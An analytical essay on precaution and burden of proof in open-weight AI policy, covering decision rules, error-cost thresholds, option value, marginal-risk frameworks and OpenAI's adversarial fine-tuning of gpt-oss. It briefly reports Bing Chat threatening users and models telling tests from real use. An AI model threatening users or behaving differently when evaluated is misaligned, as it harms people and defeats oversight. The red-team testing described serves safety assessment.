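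Cautious people can disagree about what caution requires. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that may be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink there. One scientist thinks the treatment will work, another that the lake will recover without it, and a third that the lake will die regardless. Suppose the death of the lake is worth −12 and the harm to the animals −5. The worst outcome of treating the lake is −17, because it may die anyway, while the worst outcome of leaving it alone is −12. Someone following maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, would therefore leave it alone. Someone following minimax regret would instead choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Treatment could fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by 7, so they would treat the lake.

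The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a restriction on open weights has definite drawbacks and might prevent a terrible attack, but somebody abroad might publish an equally capable model anyway. With numbers like those for the lake, someone following maximin would reject the restriction, because the worst outcome is to suffer both its drawbacks and the attack. Someone following minimax regret would accept it. People who say "better safe than sorry" rarely specify which rule they mean.

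Steel thinks Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy, since nearly any sensible rule would recommend a cheap precaution that is certain to prevent a catastrophe. His own version has three parts. First, uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat. Second, each application has to specify how much evidence it needs, what harm it addresses and what precaution it recommends. Third, the precaution has to be proportionate, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also count against it. Among consistent precautions, the cheaper ones are more efficient.

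The consistency test is the best answer to Sunstein so far, but it can also count against centralised control. Suppose advocates of control argue that nobody should take a step if there is credible evidence that it could cause grave and lasting harm, and conclude that only three companies should have the most capable models. If there is equally credible evidence that this arrangement could cause grave and lasting harm, their own rule forbids it. They would have to show that this evidence is weaker, or propose a milder precaution. Compulsory testing before release would probably pass, because a few weeks' delay would not risk comparable harm. Opponents of control, in turn, have to show that the evidence about concentrated power is as strong as the evidence about misuse.

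### Permissionless innovation

Thierer defends the opposite default in the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies, and that society should deal with problems as they arise, unless someone makes a "compelling case" that an invention will do serious harm. He believes technologies become safe largely through trial and error, so a government that bans experiments also prevents safety improvements. A typical complaint from this camp, in R Street's *Bucking the ‘mother, may I?’ mentality*, is that the US Food and Drug Administration ordered 23andMe to stop marketing a $99 home genetic test.

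His view is more moderate than its name suggests. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he writes that most people who use the phrase only mean that governments should not rush to regulate. He also accepts precautions where regulators can show that the consequences could be irreversible, immediate and catastrophic, according to Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*. Many supporters of precaution would leave ordinary inventions alone. The two camps are therefore closest on potentially catastrophic technologies, and much of their disagreement is about how strong the evidence must be to treat an AI model as one.

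Trial and error is a good policy when errors are small and people can correct them, so it is a weaker argument for publishing weights, which nobody can take back. Thierer's exception may also be too narrow. Because it requires a danger to be immediate, it would exclude slow harms such as lung disease from asbestos, where proof came too late for many victims. It would also exclude a gradual concentration of power over AI, so critics of central control should be wary of this requirement.

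### Bengio and Brooks

In his 2024 essay, Bengio put the burden on people who see no need to worry about AI. He argued that nobody knew how to get an AI more capable than humans to behave as its developers intended, and that the stakes were so high that we should want "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He thought decision theory led to the precautionary principle. When critics compared this with Pascal's wager, he replied that the probabilities were not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of human extinction.

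The 5% figure at least partly answers Manson's objection, because it goes beyond mere possibility. It is still a collection of educated guesses, and Bengio acknowledged that such polls are not enough to drive policy on their own. He demanded strong evidence from people who claim that there is nothing to worry about, but a developer can publish a particular model without claiming that. Bengio also wrote that open release was plausibly doing more good than harm to safety at the time. For later models, he wanted elected governments rather than company executives to decide where to draw the line. He also wanted safeguards against any person, company or government that might abuse such power, so his version of precaution would place a heavy burden on whoever asked to be put in charge.

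Brooks (2025), who used to run public policy at the AI company Stability AI, argues for the opposite default in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. Brooks wants governments to permit powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce at lower cost. Risk, for Brooks, depends on the probability, the harm, and how confident we are in our estimates of them. Brooks found that confidence lacking. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had said it was unclear how AI affected the balance between attackers and defenders, or what real-world effect it had on biological weapons. Brooks also argues that keeping the best models closed would create a "digital feudalism" in which everyone rents essential technology from a few companies.

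The weakest part of this case is its treatment of uncertainty. The 2025 report used "unclear" to mean that the effect might be large or small, but Brooks treats it as a reason to proceed. Brooks also asserts that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Even if that was true in August 2025, it does not necessarily apply to models that far outperform the ones Brooks described. The comparison with groceries also works against Brooks's argument that we would not accept restrictions on them without compelling evidence of harm. According to Sunstein, American regulators have banned food additives that posed more than a one-in-a-million risk of cancer.

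Brooks's strongest point is the distinction between restricting a model and asking questions about it. Brooks would, if necessary, require developers of the most advanced models to get outside evaluations before release, share the results with government institutes and document why they decided to publish. Brooks sees few good objections to this burden of production, but rejects a duty to prove a model safe before publishing it.

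### The open letter and Amodei's reply

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 brought these positions into conflict. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A government that accuses foreign companies of dumping goods below cost normally has to show underpricing and injury. Some observers feared that officials would avoid the burden of proof altogether. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) discusses a prediction that the administration would instead create a vague "regulatory risk" around Chinese models, which would protect American companies without anyone having to prove underpricing or injury.

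The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and cannot easily trace modified copies. But they argued that closed models are not automatically safe, since people can breach or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, and praised openness for allowing protections based on "real and demonstrated harms" rather than on the assumption that closed systems are safer.

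In effect, the signatories asked anyone who wants restrictions to demonstrate harm and to show that closed models are safer. It is fair to ask for evidence that closed models are safer. Whether it is fair to ask for a demonstration of harm depends on what counts as one, which the letter does not make clear. If the harm must already have happened, the signatories have rejected even the weak Rio principle, and no government could act against a catastrophe until after the first one. If it is enough to show in a controlled test that a model would enable serious harm, the request is reasonable and close to what Amodei wants.

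The signatories also made unsupported claims. They correctly wrote that open models broaden defensive capability, but open models also broaden offensive capability, and the letter gives no evidence about which effect is larger. They relied on the record of open-source software, in which many people have found and fixed flaws. The analogy is incomplete because, as the signatories had conceded, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a published model cannot remove it from other people's copies. Supporters can also slide from a modest claim to a bolder one. The letter claims that closed models are not inherently safe, whereas Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) maintains that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. Examples of closed models failing are enough to support the first claim, but the second needs evidence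 that compares the security of open and closed systems.

Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later. Anthropic had declined to sign the letter, and critics accused it of protecting its business, though the signatories had commercial interests too. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any model, open or closed, above a certain level of capability. He wrote that whether open models add risk should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

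This requires evidence from developers and, on its face, treats both kinds of model alike. It also requires the signatories to prove their claim that wider access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely. In his example from biology, a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

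Amodei too assumes things he has not shown, most importantly that tests can settle the question. A test before release can measure what a model helps people do, but not how fast a health service could vaccinate a country or how many companies would repair their software in time. The balance between attack and defence depends on these as much as on the model. Amodei also grants that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate because it too has reason to fear biological weapons, which is a reasonable hope but not yet evidence. Somebody would also have to decide which models are "sufficiently capable", run the tests or approve the testers, and act on the results. Anthropic has proposed a regulator modelled on the US aviation authority, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Such a body would have considerable power over who may publish which models,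 and whoever proposes it should have to show how others would check that power.

The signatories and Amodei disagreed less than their quarrel suggested. Neither side wanted to ban open models, and the signatories praised rigorous evaluation, though they did not ask for it to be compulsory. Neither the letter nor the reply contains a rule for unclear results. Suppose a test finds that a model makes skilled attackers somewhat faster, and nobody can tell whether defenders using the same model would cancel the advantage. The signatories would presumably release the model. Under Amodei's proposal, the developer would have done its duty by running the test, but he does not say whether it could then release the model.

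## How strong the evidence should be

Neither the open letter nor Amodei's reply settles the standard of proof. Courts inherited their standards, but one for AI models still has to be chosen. The most defensible way to choose it is to ask how much damage each kind of mistake would do.

### A threshold from the costs of error

Suppose a government is deciding whether to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, meaning that open access to it would lead to serious harm, and let D be the size of that harm. Restriction rarely prevents all the harm, since some attackers will find another model or steal this one, so let e be the share it prevents. Let C be what people lose through the restriction, whether or not the model is dangerous.

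If the government leaves access open, the expected harm is p × D. If it restricts access, people bear C for certain and still face the part of the harm that restriction doesn't prevent, which is p × (1 − e) × D. Restriction is therefore the better choice when p × e × D is greater than C. In other words, the government should restrict when p is above this threshold:

p* = C / (e × D)

The table gives the threshold for some invented numbers. The harm D is 1,000 units throughout, and a unit can be any common measure of loss.

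| Cost of restricting (C) | Restriction prevents 80% of the harm (e = 0.8) | Restriction prevents 10% of the harm (e = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5% | 20% |
| 70 | 8.75% | 70% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the standard of evidence can change even when beliefs about the model stay the same. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 10% should restrict access in both cases where restriction works well and leave it open in both cases where it works badly.

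With C at 20 and e at 0.8, restricting a harmless model wastes 20 units. Leaving a dangerous model open loses 780, because a restriction that used up 20 units would have prevented 800 units of harm. The second mistake is 39 times as bad as the first, so a 2.5% chance of danger is enough to justify a restriction. By the same arithmetic, a court that convicts only when it is 95% sure treats a wrongful conviction as 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and a court that uses the more-likely-than-not standard treats the two mistakes as equally bad. So anyone who wants proof that harm is likely before a government restricts a model implies that a needless restriction is at least as bad as a disastrous release. Some people do believe that, but they should argue for it openly.

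### Which inputs people dispute

People dispute all four inputs. Estimates of p are unreliable for harms that have never happened, and D depends on whether the imagined harm is an expensive cyberattack or a pandemic. Disputes about e and C get less attention, though these inputs can change the threshold just as much.

The value of e depends on whom a restriction would stop. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from opportunists. Sophisticated attackers can steal a model's weights, copy its abilities by training on its outputs, or use a comparable foreign model. Opportunists mostly can't, so restriction prevents more of the harm they would do. Ordinary defenders often lack these alternatives too. In the paper's baseline, which uses assumed values, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years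 to get an adequate substitute for a withheld model, and defenders take 1.43 years. On those figures, about 61% of the attackers would have a substitute within a year, compared with half of the defenders.

Commey points out that this doesn't make release the better policy, because release would also give opportunists nearly the whole benefit of the model. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions. Each came out best under some assumptions, and how often it did depended strongly on the ranges Commey allowed for the inputs. A government can't settle on a policy from a comparison like this, but it can learn what it would have to measure.

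C includes the research, business and defensive work that people lose when they can't have the model. Critics of centralised control would add the risk that the few who keep the model abuse their position. A 5% chance that concentrated control ends in a disaster as bad as the misuse would add 50 (5% of 1,000), which is one way to get from 20 to 70 in the table. Critics need evidence for that 5%, just as advocates of control need evidence for p.

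Including both fears also keeps a side from winning just by describing the biggest catastrophe. Raising the stakes lowers the standard of proof only if they rise on one side. If D is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the lowest threshold in the table falls from 2.5% to 0.25%. But if concentrated control could end in an equally big catastrophe, the same 5% chance adds 500 to the expected harm of restricting, and the threshold goes back up to 6.5%.

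Restricting a model can be wrong even if the government is certain that the model is dangerous. If restriction costs 70 and would prevent only 5% of the harm, the formula gives a threshold of 140%, which no probability can reach. The government would do better to spend the money on defences.

A low probability threshold still requires good evidence. Under a 2.5% standard, the side with the burden of proof must show that the probability of danger is above 2.5%. Distinguishing 3% from 0.3% can take better evidence than distinguishing 60% from 40%, because rare events leave so little data. Much of the quarrel over "evidence-based" AI policy comes from confusing how probable a harm must be with how good the evidence for that probability must be.

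### The value of waiting

The formula treats the decision as final, but a government can often wait and learn more. Some decisions are also much harder to undo than others. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) applied these two facts to land development. If people leave a wilderness alone, they can still build on it later, but if they build now, they can't get it back when they learn how much it was worth. Preserving it for now therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher (1997) noted in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that economists had found a similar reason to delay business investment.

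Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in the same way. Suppose a model will be useful for two six-month periods and has a 15% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it gains 10 units in each period if it is safe, but loses 100 units in total if it is dangerous.

- **Release now.** There is an 85% chance of gaining 20 and a 15% chance of losing 100, so releasing the model is worth 17 − 15 = 2.
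- **Test for one period first.** If the test reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer releases it only if it is safe, and there is one period left in which to benefit. That is worth 85% of 10, which is 8.5.

Immediate release has a positive expected value, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test. But the expected value of waiting is more than four times as high, because waiting avoids an expected loss of 15 while giving up an expected gain of 8.5 in the first period.

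This advantage comes entirely from the test. A developer that waited six months without testing would face the same 15% chance of danger with only one period of benefits left. Releasing the model would then be worth 8.5 − 15 = −6.5, so the developer should not release it, and the delay would have achieved nothing. Once a conclusive test has shown that the model is safe, any further delay loses 10 units a period and gains nothing. The argument therefore supports a delay with a specific purpose and an end date, which is much less than many people want when they call for caution.

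Real tests are also not fully conclusive. Suppose the test never raises a false alarm but misses some dangerous models. Waiting is worth 7 if it misses one in ten, but only 1 if it misses half, in which case the developer would do better to release the model immediately. The test has to catch about 57% of dangerous models for the delay to be worthwhile. It is doubtful that today's tests are that good. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They add that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

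### Learning that only release can provide

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anybody developed the land, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*. This is only partly true of AI. Researchers can learn what a model can do while its weights stay private. But some facts, such as whether criminals bother with the model and how quickly defenders adopt it, come out only when people use it, so a government that needs those facts can't get them by waiting.

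*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company deciding how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down. The company learns both by waiting and by doing. It may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about harm to others or gain more than its share from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in the worst case, no policy does better for the regulator than capping how far the company may go in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The company can still go more slowly, perhaps to keep its options open in case bad news arrives, which benefits society too.

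*Regulating Transformative Technologies* presents another economic model that supports gradual adoption when society can learn about the risks over time. In this model, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity.

These results fit hosted services better than open weights. A company can expand access to a hosted model gradually, from a thousand users to a million, but publishing the weights makes the whole model available to everyone at once. A speed limit for open models would have to cap the capability of published models and raise the cap over time. Vetted early access could provide some of the learning that comes from use in the meantime. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the regulator wants what society wants, which critics of centralised control doubt.

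### Restrictions can be irreversible too

In the example so far, the government is certain to lift the restriction. Suppose instead that the restriction has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, perhaps because the agency that runs it and the companies it protects fight to keep it. Suppose also that a permanent restriction would leave society 80 units worse off than a temporary one. The expected loss is 8, which lowers the value of waiting from 8.5 to 0.5. Releasing the model immediately is still worth 2, so it is now the better choice.

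The answer changes when the chance of a permanent restriction passes roughly 8%. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to be sure whether it is above or below 8%. Still, leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero, which is easy to do by accident. Commey's baseline, for instance, includes a loss from irreversibility for open release but none for controlled access. Commey acknowledges that controlled access could cause lasting losses through political capture or a compromised provider, and varies this loss in other runs of the model.

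The government can also make a restriction less likely to become permanent by giving it an expiry date. If this cut the chance of permanence from 10% to 2%, waiting would be worth 6.9, and testing first would again be clearly better. An expiry date works by moving the burden of proof from the restriction's opponents to its supporters, because the restriction ends unless they can show why it should continue. Advocates of a temporary restriction who object to an expiry date should expect people to doubt that they mean it to be temporary.

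### Bommasani and colleagues on evidence-based policy

Governments have to make these decisions without agreed numbers. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. If a government acts too early, it may entrench measures that don't work, but if it waits for conclusive data, it may leave society vulnerable. In the 2025 edition of their survey, they put the second danger more strongly, warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the harm at all (quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

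Hardly anybody opposes using evidence, but people disagree about what to do when there isn't much of it. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence people submit to American regulators, two administrations with sharply different views of regulation both issued directives treating evidence as the foundation of policy.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should rest on evidence that meets "a high evidentiary standard". The seventeen researchers made this case in September 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed that month. They feared that major laws might do more harm than good if legislators did not understand the risks. They called for research on how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies, more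 transparency from developers, and early-warning systems for dangerous capabilities.

They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. This is the most useful part of their proposal because people who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Agreeing beforehand also stops either side from changing the standard after seeing the results.

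The error-cost formula only partly supports Bommasani and colleagues' main claim. A highly committal policy usually has a high cost, which raises the threshold, but the threshold also depends on the harm the policy would prevent. In the table, an 8.75% chance of danger justifies a restriction that costs 70 and works well, so a drastic policy can be right even when the harm will probably never happen. It would be reasonable for them to ask for good evidence that the chance is above 8.75%. But if they want evidence that the harm is likely, they also need to argue that a needless restriction would be about as bad as the harm, and they don't.

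### The reply from Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that setting a very high standard can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence, and that the evidence already available is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings.

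Much of the money for AI research also comes from companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues point out that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors, one of whom was a vice president at Meta. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies.

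These are good reasons to distrust a reassuring lack of evidence, but we can't use them to work out how much higher the true risk is. The biases also don't all favour the view that AI is safe. A company that sells access to a closed model has a motive to exaggerate the danger of open ones. If somebody has undisclosed ties, we should check their argument more carefully, but the ties don't refute it.

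Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They print three quotations with the subjects blacked out and ask readers to guess the sources. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The others are from a 1990 paper against action on climate change and a 2024 letter against SB 1047. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but someone with a good reason to wait would use much the same words. The exercise therefore shows that the argument can be abused, but not that it is wrong about AI.

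The tobacco companies were culpable because of what they knew. By the 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and a 1954 study found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. According to the California report, the companies' own research confirmed the danger while they publicly emphasised uncertainty, and American cigarette packets carried no compulsory warning until 1966. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* argues that AI companies now have a similar opportunity to play down known dangers, because they do much of the research on AI safety and have become more secretive about their results since 2020.

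The tobacco industry's case differs from that of AI in two important ways. Smokers were already dying in large numbers when the industry asked for more proof, whereas the worst feared misuses of AI have not happened. AI companies have also sometimes volunteered alarming findings. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Bommasani, Singer and their co-authors discuss the tobacco industry at length but decline to suggest that AI companies have the same motives. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a company with private evidence about its own product should not be the one to decide when the public has seen enough evidence.

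### Process rules and substantive rules

The most valuable part of the reply is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it, for example by requiring them to test, document or report. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing knowledge.

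The arithmetic mostly supports them. With the same harm of 1,000, a reporting rule that caused a loss of 1 unit and prevented 5% of the harm would be worthwhile if the chance of danger were above 2%. A small loss isn't enough by itself to justify a rule, since one that caused the same loss but prevented just a thousandth of the harm would only break even if the danger were certain. But the main benefit of a process rule is that it improves later decisions. In the two-period example, a conclusive test raised the value of the best decision from 2 to 8.5, so it would have been worth giving up as much as 6.5 for it.

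The two groups disagree most clearly about computing power. The United States and the European Union had used the amount of computation needed to train a model to decide which models their rules covered. Bommasani, Arora and their co-authors objected in 2024 that no solid evidence supported the chosen thresholds, and wanted more rigorous studies. Casper and colleagues concede that computation is a poor measure of danger, but reply that if a rule only requires developers to register their models, a badly chosen threshold leads at worst to some unnecessary paperwork. They are right about registration, because it makes little sense to demand strong evidence before asking companies for evidence. The objection to the thresholds is much stronger if the same threshold is used to decide who may publish a model.

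They list 15 process goals, including registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, in February 2025 the United States had fully met only one, by having a government AI institute, while the European Union had met nine. They think these duties must be compulsory, partly because lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing where a court might later find them.

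Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They reply that process rules are usually much lighter than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding practices. This is a fair answer for those three companies, but it does little to address the burden on a university or small company that wants to publish a capable model and has no compliance department.

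The second objection is that process rules are a slippery slope towards heavier regulation. They reply that any heavier regulation will follow because the new information persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information. That should reassure people who worry only that regulators will act on facts, but not those who expect an agency with a register and a staff of inspectors to look for more to control whatever the facts turn out to be. Such an agency could make a temporary restriction permanent, so this risk should be counted among the rule's drawbacks.

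### How far the two camps still disagree

The two camps have since moved closer together. In a Stanford HAI interview, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (July 2025), Bommasani acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation. He wanted policy to help produce evidence faster, through incentives for outside testing before release and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. The California report, of which he was a lead writer, also accepts simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past cases as evidence, as well as observed harm. It notes that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

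That leaves substantive rules, where the "high" standard called for earlier still has no agreed meaning, and a problem with open weights that neither camp has resolved. One of the 15 goals is that developers should monitor and report how people use their models after release. Anthropic can do this from its own records, but Moonshot can't see how people use the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro they have downloaded. A law that requires Moonshot to report what it can find out is a process rule, but one that requires a full record of use effectively bans open weights, even if its text never mentions them.

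The compulsory tests that Amodei wants could also turn from a process rule into a substantive one. A duty to run a test and publish the results is a process rule that places a modest burden on developers, and weak evidence of danger is enough to justify it. If a developer may not release its model until a regulator is satisfied with the results, the rule is substantive, and the regulator needs evidence that meets the higher threshold. A law that requires testing should therefore specify which results would stop a release and what happens if the regulator keeps asking for more tests.

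## Added risk, and compared with what

Being useful to a weapon-maker is not enough reason to keep something from the public, since chemistry textbooks are useful in that way and libraries still lend them. A law that specifies which test results should stop a release therefore also has to specify what to compare them with. The usual answer is marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

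Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* that researchers at a Princeton and Stanford workshop proposed this approach in September 2023. That December, a policy brief recommended judging open models against closed ones or older technologies.

The idea caught on partly because it keeps restrictions in proportion to the danger, the reason given in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). It is also practical, because a developer can put the same questions to two models and compare the answers, whereas nobody can measure a model's total danger to society. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason, explaining that OpenAI emphasised added risk more than in its earlier releases because it could do so little once the weights were public.

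### The six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk. One of its examples is making fake nude pictures of someone without their consent.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups, who target people they know as well as celebrities.
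2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. People had long made such pictures with Photoshop, and users of one bot on the messaging service Telegram had made over 100,000.
3. Establish the existing defences. Social media companies can remove the pictures, and a non-profit organisation coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and others can then use it without any skill in editing photographs. Several real cases had already occurred.
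5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the added risk. Many image generators run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can contain them, but websites can take down versions tailored for this purpose.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For example, better safeguards on future models would do nothing about the models already in circulation.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They thought the added risk was low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. They said this second conclusion assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not drastically change the balance between attack and defence.

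### What earlier studies had left out

They then scored seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, on whether they had covered the six steps.

| Type of misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Added risk | New defences | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Cyberattacks | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
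| Disinformation | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Voice-cloning scams | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Fake nude images | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Child sexual abuse images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete, and four contained no evidence of added risk. The disinformation study, for instance, had evidence that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but Kapoor and colleagues think propagandists probably spend much more on distribution, such as running fake accounts that moderators don't catch. The study of biological weapons did not compare a model's help with what people could find on the internet, or examine how a lone attacker would manage without a model.

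Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. They also chose the seven studies themselves, and included some that were never meant to compare open models with anything. The table is good evidence that hardly anyone had measured the added risk by early 2024. Citing it as proof that the added risk was small would be an argument from ignorance.

The US government also found the evidence inconclusive. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported that current evidence did not justify restricting open weights, though the agency did not rule out future restrictions. It proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act on it. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), the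 NTIA wanted the government to maintain a portfolio of risk cases and thresholds for this purpose. Open release would remain the default, and the government would have to keep checking whether it should. President Biden had commissioned the report in an executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

Conclusions about the models of early 2024 are weak evidence about those of late 2026. Kapoor and colleagues illustrated the abilities of open models with Llama 2, which could spot a common type of flaw in a few pasted lines of faulty code. By October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro could complete most of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test. There is also more evidence now, including more trials of how much models help people. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would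 meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Most evaluators, though, still do not systematically compare models with what is already available, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The best-documented use of marginal risk in a real decision is OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025. The two gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first language models with open weights since 2019. Developers had usually tested whether an open model refused harmful requests, but such tests reveal little about a model that anyone can retrain. So before the release, OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger model for misuse, assuming an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time.

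Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. They compared the biology version with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open models, and the hacking version only with o3.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked two questions beyond its usual tests and answered no to both. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This threshold is absolute, so it doesn't depend on what other models can do. The second question, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open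 models.

All the models scored higher than about four in five PhD-level biologists on a multiple-choice biology test of practical know-how that experts seldom write down. But on two tests of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, they all fell short of the expert scores OpenAI used for comparison. In the hacking tests, no version could break into any of the simulated networks unaided.

The baseline for the second question changed while OpenAI was working on it. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. On tests by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, the version of gpt-oss trained for misuse scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and found them good enough that gpt-oss would no longer significantly advance the state of the art, even though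 its own capabilities had not changed.

The comparison was also unequal, because OpenAI didn't retrain the Chinese models for misuse and mostly ran them without a browser in its own tests. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. But gpt-oss was clearly ahead of them on one of the tests of laboratory mistakes, even before any extra training.

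In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object that OpenAI relied on a "moving target" and its own internal framework, without external oversight. Outside reviewers did examine the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. But the reviewers could only advise. OpenAI chose the baseline, determined what counted as a significant advance, and made the final decision.

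### Five baselines for one model

OpenAI could have compared gpt-oss with at least five things, and the answer would have varied a great deal.

| Compared with | Evidence | Added biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Gpt-oss outscored most experts on practical know-how, but not on finding mistakes in procedures | Possibly large for a novice |
| Web search | Two studies of earlier models found no significant advantage over the internet, but gpt-oss could answer some questions about procedures that are not online | Some, of unknown size |
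| The best open model | Gpt-oss was ahead on some tests and level on others | Small |
| The best closed model | Gpt-oss was about level with o3 on one test and mostly behind on the others | None from greater capability, some from the loss of monitoring |
| The model likely to appear within three months | DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar open models within weeks | Close to none |

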